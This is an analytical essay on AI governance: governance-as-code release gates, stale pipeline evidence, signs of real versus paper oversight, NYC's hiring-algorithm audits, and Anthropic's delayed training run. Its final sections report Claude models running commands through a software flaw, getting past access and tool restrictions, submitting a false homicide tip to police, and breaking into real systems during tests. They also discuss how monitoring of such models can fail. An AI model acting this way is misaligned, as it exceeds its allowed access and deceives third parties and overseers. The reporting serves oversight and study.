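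Some duties are hard to automate. AI can't guard a data centre in person or shorten a compulsory six-month wait, and Ohm adds rules that require a board's scrutiny or public consultation. Several of these rules exist to ensure human attention, so automating the work would defeat their purpose.

The main objection to a trigger is that the danger may arrive before the compliance tool does. O'Keefe and Frazier concede in *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026) that their sample clause does not force the secretary to make the finding, and that an administration opposed to regulation could delay it. Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed them, noted that California has often set emissions limits for cars before the technology to meet them existed, which gave manufacturers a reason to develop it. Frazier suggested a deadline after which the law would take effect anyway. That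 would answer much of the objection, but it would bring back the risk of regulating too early.

Rozenshtein also raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. Frazier replied that firms would have little incentive to game automated compliance because it offers them no reward. But in their paper, he and O'Keefe suggest rewards, including fewer inspections and a presumption of compliance for firms that properly use an approved tool. They would deny these benefits to firms that fed the tool misleading information. To find those firms, a regulator would have to check more than the tool's output, which is harder to do with fewer inspections.

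Ohm also warns that cheap compliance could tempt legislators to write rules too complex for people to understand. A small firm would then depend on AI to work out what the law requires, and would struggle to notice when the AI was wrong.

### From a sentence to a blocked release

Cheaply drafted rules have more effect on conduct if ignoring them has consequences. Developers usually release software through a pipeline, an automated series of steps that builds, tests and publishes each version. "Governance as code" means writing a rule as a check in this pipeline, so that a failed check can stop the release. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that software checks will become the only feasible way to comply, because AI systems are too complex and change too often for manual methods.

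*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) presents 43 such checks for the AI Act. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adapts OSCAL, a format NIST developed for cybersecurity, so that software can read both the rules for an AI system and the test results. One file can refer to the AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, which could save a company from documenting the same test three times.

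Suppose a lender has the rule "no release without a bias test on current data" for a model that approves loans. The lender's staff first have to decide what those words mean.

| Words in the rule | What the lender decides |
|---|---|
| "release" | Any change to the model, its data or its settings that affects applicants |
| "bias test" | The approval rate for applicants under 25, divided by the rate for older applicants |
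| "current data" | Applications from the last 90 days, run through the exact version awaiting release |
| "no" | The pipeline stops, and only the head of risk can make a written exception |

The sentence doesn't even require the model to pass the test. The lender has to add that, and choose a pass mark, say 0.80.

Where a law asks only for an "appropriate" level of something, Paul and Nandy want the company to declare how it reached its number. For resistance to attacks and errors, they use

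minimum = the larger of (industry floor) and (documented level − tolerated drop)

If the company reports a success rate of 95% in its documentation and tolerates a drop of 3 points, and the industry floor is 90%, then the minimum is 92%. People can still dispute each input, but they can see all three.

The lender next records its decisions in a policy file stored with the model's code. In the format that Cilla Ugarte and colleagues propose, the file lists the measure, the threshold, the reason for the threshold, the risk it addresses, and whether a failure should block the release, trigger a warning or only be logged.

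The pipeline then runs the test. If the model approves 66 of 200 applicants under 25 (33%) and 600 of 1,200 older ones (50%), the ratio is 0.66. The testing software saves this result in a signed record with digital fingerprints of the model and the data. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

Finally, the gate, the part of the pipeline that permits or stops a release, looks for a valid record. In plain words, the check is:

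```
Allow the release only if a test record exists in which
  the model's fingerprint matches the version awaiting release
  the data's fingerprint matches the current test data
  the data cover the last 90 days
  the signature belongs to the independent testing team
  the ratio is at least 0.80
Otherwise, block the release and write to the log
```

The ratio is too low, so the gate writes:

```
30 November 2026, 14:02    Release 4.7    BLOCKED
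Bias test, applicants under 25: 0.66 (minimum 0.80)
Data: 1 September to 29 November 2026
Signed by: independent testing team
Open action: reduce the age gap and test again
```

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues ran a similar set of checks on a public dataset of 1,000 German credit records. The age ratio was 0.286, below the minimum of 0.50 in their policy, so a blocking rule would have stopped the training. Their software recorded the failure and opened a task to fix it. (The lead author founded the company that maintains the software.)

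The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had to persuade product managers to delay a launch. A gate like this blocks the launch by default, so the product manager has to ask for an exception and sign the request. This may be the best argument for governance as code, but it depends on who can grant exceptions and how freely they do.

### When a test result is out of date

A requirement that test results be current is hard to enforce. Running every test after every change takes a lot of computing, so pipelines reuse a test's old result when nothing that could affect it has changed. This works only if the developers have listed everything that could affect the result.

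Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, measured how often those lists fall short. They replayed 38,083 changes from the histories of 714 public pipelines. For 3.3% of the changes, the pipeline's rules would have reused at least one result after the code or settings behind it had changed, and 31% of the pipelines had this problem at least once. Many such changes are harmless, but in a sample of 40 examined by hand, 14 would plausibly have altered the result. Evaluation steps, which produce the evidence for a release, were the most likely to be out of date.

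One of the pipelines produces home valuations for the assessor's office of Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024 its developers corrected a line in the script that calculates how fair the valuations are. They had not listed that script as something the evaluation depended on, so the pipeline would have kept the old fairness figures. They added the scripts to the list in August 2024, and the replay found no stale results in the next 141 changes. Because this was a replay, it doesn't show that the office ever relied on an outdated figure.

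Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also built a gate and tested it against nine faults and tricks, such as a team signing off its own test or presenting a result from an older model. It stopped eight. It missed the ninth, in which someone had changed how a fairness test defined its groups. Nobody had listed that definition as something the test depended on, so the gate accepted the old result.

Much of this problem can be fixed without rerunning many more steps. When the researchers had software list the code that each step uses, the share of changes with a stale result fell from 3.3% to 0.4%. The share of steps that the pipeline had to run again rose from 16.6% to 18.4%.

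### What a passed check leaves out

Even an up-to-date test may be the wrong one for the people affected. The lender's ratio compares approval rates by age, so it would not show whether young borrowers pay higher interest or whether recent immigrants are discouraged from applying. Somebody has to think of those questions, ideally after talking to applicants. The format that Cilla Ugarte and colleagues propose has a field for recording such consultation, but software can only check that the field is filled in, not whether anyone listened to the people consulted.

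Small choices of definition can also decide whether a fairness check passes. For gender, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues report a ratio of 0.818, just above their minimum of 0.80. They also report a "positive rate" of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, which gives a ratio of 0.787, just below the minimum. The two ratios may come from different parts of the data. But if the rule used the share of people without the "positive" outcome, 64.84% of women and 72.32% of men, the ratio would be 0.90, well above the minimum. Whoever writes the policy file chooses which outcome to count, and few managers would recognise that choice as a decision about fairness.

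Bias in a chatbot's advice is even harder to quantify. Paul and Nandy measure eight features of the text, including the frequency of hedging and the number of figures, and test whether these change with the customer's apparent age, income, region or gender. They acknowledge that this will miss any bias that those features don't capture.

Passing the check can therefore itself become a formality. A team whose release is blocked the day before a launch could improve the model, but it could also ask to lower the pass mark to 0.65, ask to move the age limit from 25 to 30, or wait a week and test a slightly different set of applicants. Each change to the policy file leaves a dated record, which a paper policy usually doesn't, but the record only helps if somebody outside the team reads it. If nobody does, the result will be means–ends decoupling, in which the lender follows its rule at every release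 but young applicants fare no better.

A gate also can't stop a system that never goes through it. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that searches a company's technical logs for unregistered AI systems. That might find a chatbot that engineers added to a product without telling the compliance team, but probably not an employee using a public chatbot on a personal phone.

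### Hours saved and harm prevented

Most of the evidence so far concerns speed and technical feasibility. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of ways to build responsible-AI rules into the running of AI systems. Many proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic working conditions or over a long period.

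Paul and Nandy tested their automated checks on two companies' systems, which makes their study one of the more realistic. One system was a chatbot that gave advice in a regulated field. A manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours and found eight problems. The automated checks found the same eight in 18 hours, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing the failures. Paul and Nandy don't say whether they wrote the checks before or after the audit, which matters because a check is much easier to write once someone has found the problem.

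One of the eight problems shows what frequent checks can add. The company rebuilt the chatbot's library of documents every week without retesting the chatbot. Over six weeks, the chatbot's rate of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The company's written description of the system stayed the same throughout, but the automated check detected the first rebuild. Paul and Nandy don't report whether the company then fixed the chatbot or whether its customers got better answers.

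Cook County comes closest to a lasting change in practice, since its developers corrected their pipeline and the problem stopped. But they did so on their own initiative, and the replay measured out-of-date results, not whether homeowners received fairer valuations. None of these studies compared the harm done by organisations that use such gates with that done by similar organisations that don't.

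Even less direct evidence supports using templates as a minimum, but the idea would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could find several hundred small charities without an AI policy and offer a one-page policy to a random half of them. Six months later, they could use an anonymous survey to ask staff at all the charities whether they had put a client's details into a public chatbot.

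## How to tell whether oversight is real

A trial with several hundred charities could show whether a one-page policy helps on average, but a customer or regulator usually has to judge a single organisation from whatever papers it agrees to hand over. American prosecutors have a similar problem when they investigate a company for a crime. They have to decide how much credit it deserves for its compliance programme, and most large companies can produce one.

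### Three questions from prosecutors

The US Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives prosecutors three questions to ask about a company's compliance programme. Is it well designed? Does the company apply it earnestly and in good faith, with enough resources and authority for it to function? Does it work in practice? Prosecutors decide case by case and allow for the company's size, industry and legal setting, so they don't expect a small software firm to have a compliance office like a bank's.

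The September 2024 version is still current. The law firm Pillsbury reports that in March 2026 the department replaced its divisions' separate corporate enforcement policies with a single one for almost all criminal cases against organisations. Prosecutors still use the 2024 questions to assess compliance programmes, according to an article on Mondaq.

A company with a good template could do well on the first question without changing anything else, because much of a programme's design is visible in the text. The second question is about decoupling, since a programme without money or authority will probably not be put into practice. The third also covers means–ends decoupling.

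One way to judge resources is to compare them with what the company spends elsewhere. According to NAVEX, which sells compliance software, department official Nicole Argentieri said at the release of the 2024 version that prosecutors would consider whether companies put the same resources and technology into compliance data as into their business. A company would do badly on that test if it gave its product teams the best AI models available but gave its AI officer only a spreadsheet.

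A customer can ask a supplier for documents but, unlike a prosecutor, cannot compel it to produce them. A supplier that refuses may have nothing to show, or it may be protecting other clients' secrets. The customer can offer to read the records at the supplier's office with the names removed. A supplier worried only about secrecy has much less reason to refuse that offer.

### What to ask for

For AI, the three questions lead to requests like these:

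| Sign of real oversight | What to request | What a paper programme would show instead | How a company could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects refused or altered | The original proposal, the dated reasons and the system as it now runs | A diagram of the review process | Relabel a project that failed for other reasons |
| Power to stop a release | The name of the person who can stop one, and the last time they did | A committee that "advises" | Give the power to someone who would never use it |
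| Budget and staff | Hours and money spent last year, compared with the product teams' | A job title | Count people who mostly do other work |
| Recorded exceptions | Every exception, with its reason, signature and end date | No list, or a list with nothing on it | Record only the trivial ones |
| Incidents found internally | A log of when each incident happened, when staff found it and when they fixed it | An empty log, or only incidents that outsiders reported | Log small faults and leave out serious ones |
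| Sanctions | Penalties for breaches, with the rank of each person but no names | A sentence saying that breaches "may" lead to discipline | Punish only junior staff |
| Local departures from the template | The changes from the original text, with the reason for each | The company's name in the blanks | Have an AI system invent local details |
| Staff answers to test cases | Answers from employees whom the checker picks | Completion rates for a training course | Coach staff on the cases beforehand |

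A genuine programme may lack several of these. A twelve-person company that uses one approved chatbot may never have refused a project or punished anyone. An empty list of exceptions is especially hard to interpret. If a lender has put 300 model releases through an automated bias check and nobody has asked for an exception, the models may all be good, the pass mark may be too low, or engineers may have found a way round the check.

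A company that reports 40 incidents a year may just be looking harder for them than one that reports none. The dates in an incident log are more useful than the total, because the gap between when an incident happened and when staff found it shows how well the company monitors its own systems.

A refusal is the most convincing evidence of oversight when somebody lost something because of it. The best person to ask is the manager who wanted the project, who has no reason to flatter the ethics team and will remember whether the project had already been abandoned before the refusal. If the project went ahead with changes, the checker can also look at the product. For example, if an organization's records state that its hiring tool no longer scores candidates' video interviews, anyone who applies for a job there can find out whether that is true.

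Test cases take more work but depend least on the company's own records. A checker could write ten short cases based on the policy and put them to 30 employees picked from the staff list. Suppose 27 know they may not upload a client's contract to a public chatbot, but only eight know who can approve an exception. The ban has reached the staff, but the approval procedure probably hasn't. Before blaming the staff, the checker should make sure the policy gives a clear answer, since two readers of the Australian universities' AI policies often classified the same case differently. Staff who know a rule may still break it, so good answers show only that the policy has reached them.

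### Why a refusal counts for more than a policy

A sign is informative if real programmes have it much more often than paper ones do. The calculation uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after = odds before × (share of real programmes with the sign ÷ share of paper programmes with the sign)

A published AI policy is weak evidence that a supplier's AI programme is real if programmes that exist only on paper are almost as likely to have one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a customer thinks a supplier's programme is as likely to be real as to exist only on paper, so the odds are 1. If 98% of real programmes and 90% of paper ones have a published policy, finding that the supplier has one raises the odds to 98/90, or about 1.09. The probability that the programme is real rises from 50% to about 52%.

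The supplier then produces a documented refusal. If 60% of real programmes and 10% of those that exist only on paper could do that, the customer should multiply the odds that the programme is real by six. That brings them to 6.5 to 1, a probability of 87%.

| What the customer learns | Real programmes | Paper programmes | Probability that the programme is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 50% |
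| It has a published policy | 98% | 90% | 52% |
| It also has a documented refusal | 60% | 10% | 87% |
| It has a policy but no documented refusal | 40% | 90% | 33% |

As the last row shows, failing to produce a refusal also counts, though less. Four in ten real programmes could not produce one either.

The customer can multiply the ratios like this only if the signs are independent, meaning that among real programmes, and separately among paper ones, having one sign doesn't make the other more likely. Suppose the supplier also provides a list of exceptions, which 60% of real programmes and 10% of paper ones have. Multiplying the odds by six again would raise the probability from 87% to 98%. But if the same employee made up both records together, the second adds no evidence, and the customer should stay at 87%. Eight signs from one compliance office may be little stronger evidence than one.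 A refusal that a product manager confirms and a budget that the finance department confirms are closer to independent.

The result also depends on the customer's initial estimate. If the customer had good reason to think that only one in ten programmes in that industry was real, the same policy and refusal would raise the probability that this programme is real to just 42%.

AI drafting can weaken what used to be strong evidence of real oversight. If a chatbot can write a plausible record of a refusal, with a proposal, minutes and a reasoned decision, perhaps 40% of paper programmes will have one. The record then multiplies the odds that oversight is real by only 1.5, and the customer who started from even odds ends at 62%. Checkers can respond by asking for evidence that text alone can't supply, such as the product manager's account or the system itself.

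It also matters who chooses the evidence. A company that has considered 200 AI projects will have dropped a few, and it can present the most suitable one as an ethical success. A checker who asks for every decision made in March also gets the routine ones, and can see what share of all the decisions changed anything.

### New York's hiring law

The strongest available test is re-performance, which means repeating a control independently. State auditors showed how much it can add when they repeated New York City's own checks under its law on hiring algorithms.

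New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers may not use such a tool in the city unless it has had a bias audit and they have given candidates the required notices. An independent auditor must do the audit every year, and the employer must publish a summary. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

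For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and notices in the autumn of 2023. The students searched as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour per employer. After checking what the students found and writing to employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

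The data don't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and 124 of the 391 had no open jobs in the city at the time. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it, and of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it didn't.

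Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the rest are violating the law or are outside its scope. One employer said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York because of the law. That may be a real change in practice, but outsiders can't distinguish it from ignoring the law.

In the audits that employers did publish, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that in their experience many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a very bad result and still comply, but someone might use that result to sue it for discrimination. Employers with bad results therefore have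 a reason not to publish them, and the published results are probably better than audit results overall.

The 18 employers also had only 13 different reports, because some had posted the same one as their software vendor. The city lets employers pool their data for an audit, but Wright and colleagues say each employer still has to publish its own report. Like Delve's identical test results, a shared report leaves readers unsure whether anyone examined the particular company.

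A larger collection of audits had the same weaknesses. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits published by November 2024. These covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the history an outsider would need to see whether a tool had improved.

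Missing data can hide a poor result even in an accurate audit. Most of the audits reported nothing that would suggest a violation of the 0.8 rule, but Gerchick and colleagues showed that many of the tools could fall below it once applicants of unknown sex or race are counted. In an invented example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women state their sex, and the tool advances 500 of the men and 450 of the women, so the published ratio is 0.90. Another 500 men and 500 women leave the question blank, and the tool advances 250 of those men but only 100 of the women. When all applicants are included, the ratio is 0.73. The auditor calculated the published ratio correctly from the available data, so anyone who repeated the calculation would get the same answer and miss the problem.

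### What happened when the state repeated the city's checks

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city department had mostly waited for complaints, and it received two in that period. It had also reviewed a group of companies for compliance, a check that the state's auditors could repeat.

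The city had found one problem, but DiNapoli's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). They also tested the complaints system by calling the 311 hotline with questions about hiring tools, and three quarters of their calls never reached the right department. That could partly explain why there were only two complaints.

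According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit found the city's enforcement "ineffective". Enforcement matters most when employers don't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The department had particular trouble in those cases, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

If all 17 instances were violations, the city's review caught about 6% of them. Wright and colleagues put the highest possible fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. A company that broke the law and came up for review would have faced an expected fine of about $32,000 at most, and most companies never came up for review. An employer with a bad result may well find that expected fine cheaper than publishing the result.

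The 17 instances are only potential violations. State auditors also can't see how much weight an employer gives to a score, so the law may not have applied to some of the companies, and one company may account for more than one instance. Still, the gap between one and 17 is hard to explain by differences of interpretation alone. Someone who read only the city's records would have seen two complaints and one violation in two years, and might reasonably have thought that employers were obeying the law.

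The state repeated the city's review of companies but did not repeat the bias audits. To repeat an audit, a second auditor would need the applicants' records and the exact version of the tool. Employers usually lease these tools, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's system and training data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different results for the same tool, and an outsider couldn't tell whether dishonesty caused the difference.

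Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to adopt most of the audit's 13 recommendations. Repeating the review of the 32 companies in a year would be an easy way to find out whether it has done so.

New York has a similar problem with its own use of AI. City & State (2026) reported in August that a later state audit criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. Agencies may be reporting more carefully or using more AI, but neither would show how many tools are missing from the list. An auditor could get a rough idea by counting the unreported AI tools in three agencies' software contracts.

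### Anthropic's delayed training run

The signs are harder to apply to a company that publishes a lot about itself. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. On 30 November, it announced that it had delayed a training run anyway.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

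The company changed a project for a stated reason at a known time, and it also moved staff. Few companies with an AI policy could show as much. The staff transfer may be better evidence than the delay, which is easy to announce. Moving 100 engineers to new jobs leaves traces in budgets and reporting lines, and many of them will talk to friends at other companies.

The delay is weaker evidence that anyone at Anthropic can stop a training run against its leaders' wishes. Amodei announced it himself as the company's decision, so it shows that the leadership was willing to wait in November. If a safety team had halted the run over his objections, that would be evidence of a check that might still work under a different chief executive, or under Amodei in a worse year. An outsider would also want to see the training schedule from before the decision, because any company could claim that a project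 already running late had been delayed for safety. There is no sign that Anthropic did so.

How much Anthropic lost by the delay is disputed. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the loss "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading proves little, and the essay announcing the delay contained other news, including a plan for legislation. But if restraint raises a company's share price, a company that cared only about its share price might also announce restraint. Investors similarly rewarded companies for announcing executive pay plans, whether or not the companies went on to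 use them.

Outside forecasters expect the six-week delay to have little effect on the pace of AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the AI Futures Project's model estimates it will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect can be this small because Anthropic continued its other research in the meantime.

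The group rated a second measure in the same essay more highly. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic did this the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so the similar results don't confirm each other. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and can end it.

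Anthropic said it needed the delay for security and alignment, so the test is whether those are better in January than they were in November. Slowing the field wasn't the main stated purpose, so a small effect on capabilities doesn't make the delay a sham. To measure security, the company could hire the same outside team to try to steal the model weights before and after the delay, and publish how far the team got each time. Progress on alignment is much harder to measure. If neither has improved and the run starts anyway, the delay will have been sincere but useless, which is an example of means–ends decoupling.

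It is also hard to say how much the delay should change anyone's opinion. The customer in the invented example could imagine hundreds of suppliers and guess how many of those with oversight only on paper would have a refusal on file. Only a handful of companies train models like these, and nobody knows how often an insincere one would delay a run by six weeks. It probably wouldn't happen often, since its competitors would keep going.

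### The incidents Anthropic reported

Seven weeks earlier, Anthropic had published a less flattering document, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had notified each agency.

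Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, used a police web form to submit a tip about an unsolved murder. The model's task was to make up and carry out example tasks on random web pages. It wrote that it might have seen someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not thought to rule out forms.

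The tip was dated 18 July, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They had flagged the tip as spam and never passed it on to investigators, so the incident probably became public only because Anthropic found and reported it. That counts as an incident found internally, and a company whose programme existed only on paper would have had good reason to say nothing. But for about two months, Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect that a model had sent false evidence to the police. A score based on published documents, like the one for the White House commitments, would probably include credit for the report but no deduction for the delay.

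An earlier case took longer to find. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet, though Claude had been told that it was in a simulation. In August, while preparing material for the outside evaluator METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

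Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding the known cases again is some evidence that the method works. But using Claude to review Claude's conduct is a weakness, because the reviewer may miss a problem for the same reason the model under review did.

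After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It said the access would stay off until it had confirmed that its monitoring could "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is a real restriction, and it makes testing worse, because a simulated web is a poorer test for a model that will use the live one. Outsiders can't see whether the access is off, and Anthropic hasn't yet defined "reliably" with a number.

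The number is easier to supply. Someone outside the monitoring team could plant 50 forbidden actions, such as false form submissions, in the records of ordinary tests and count how many the monitoring catches. Even 50 out of 50 would leave some doubt, because a system that misses 6% of such actions would catch all 50 about one time in 20. But the result would be far more informative than a statement that monitoring has improved, and Anthropic could publish it on the day it restores access.

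Most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from Anthropic. It withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so few people can check its view that the impact was minimal. Philadelphia is an exception, because the authorities there confirmed the false tip, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Amodei conceded the general problem in a September essay, where he wrote of the company's long reports on its models that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

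As a remedy, Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. He says Anthropic has begun working with some, and he wants the law to require them at every frontier developer. They could do what the state's auditors did in New York, by choosing their own sample of transcripts and searching it again. The public will learn more from them if they can publish findings that the company would have left out.
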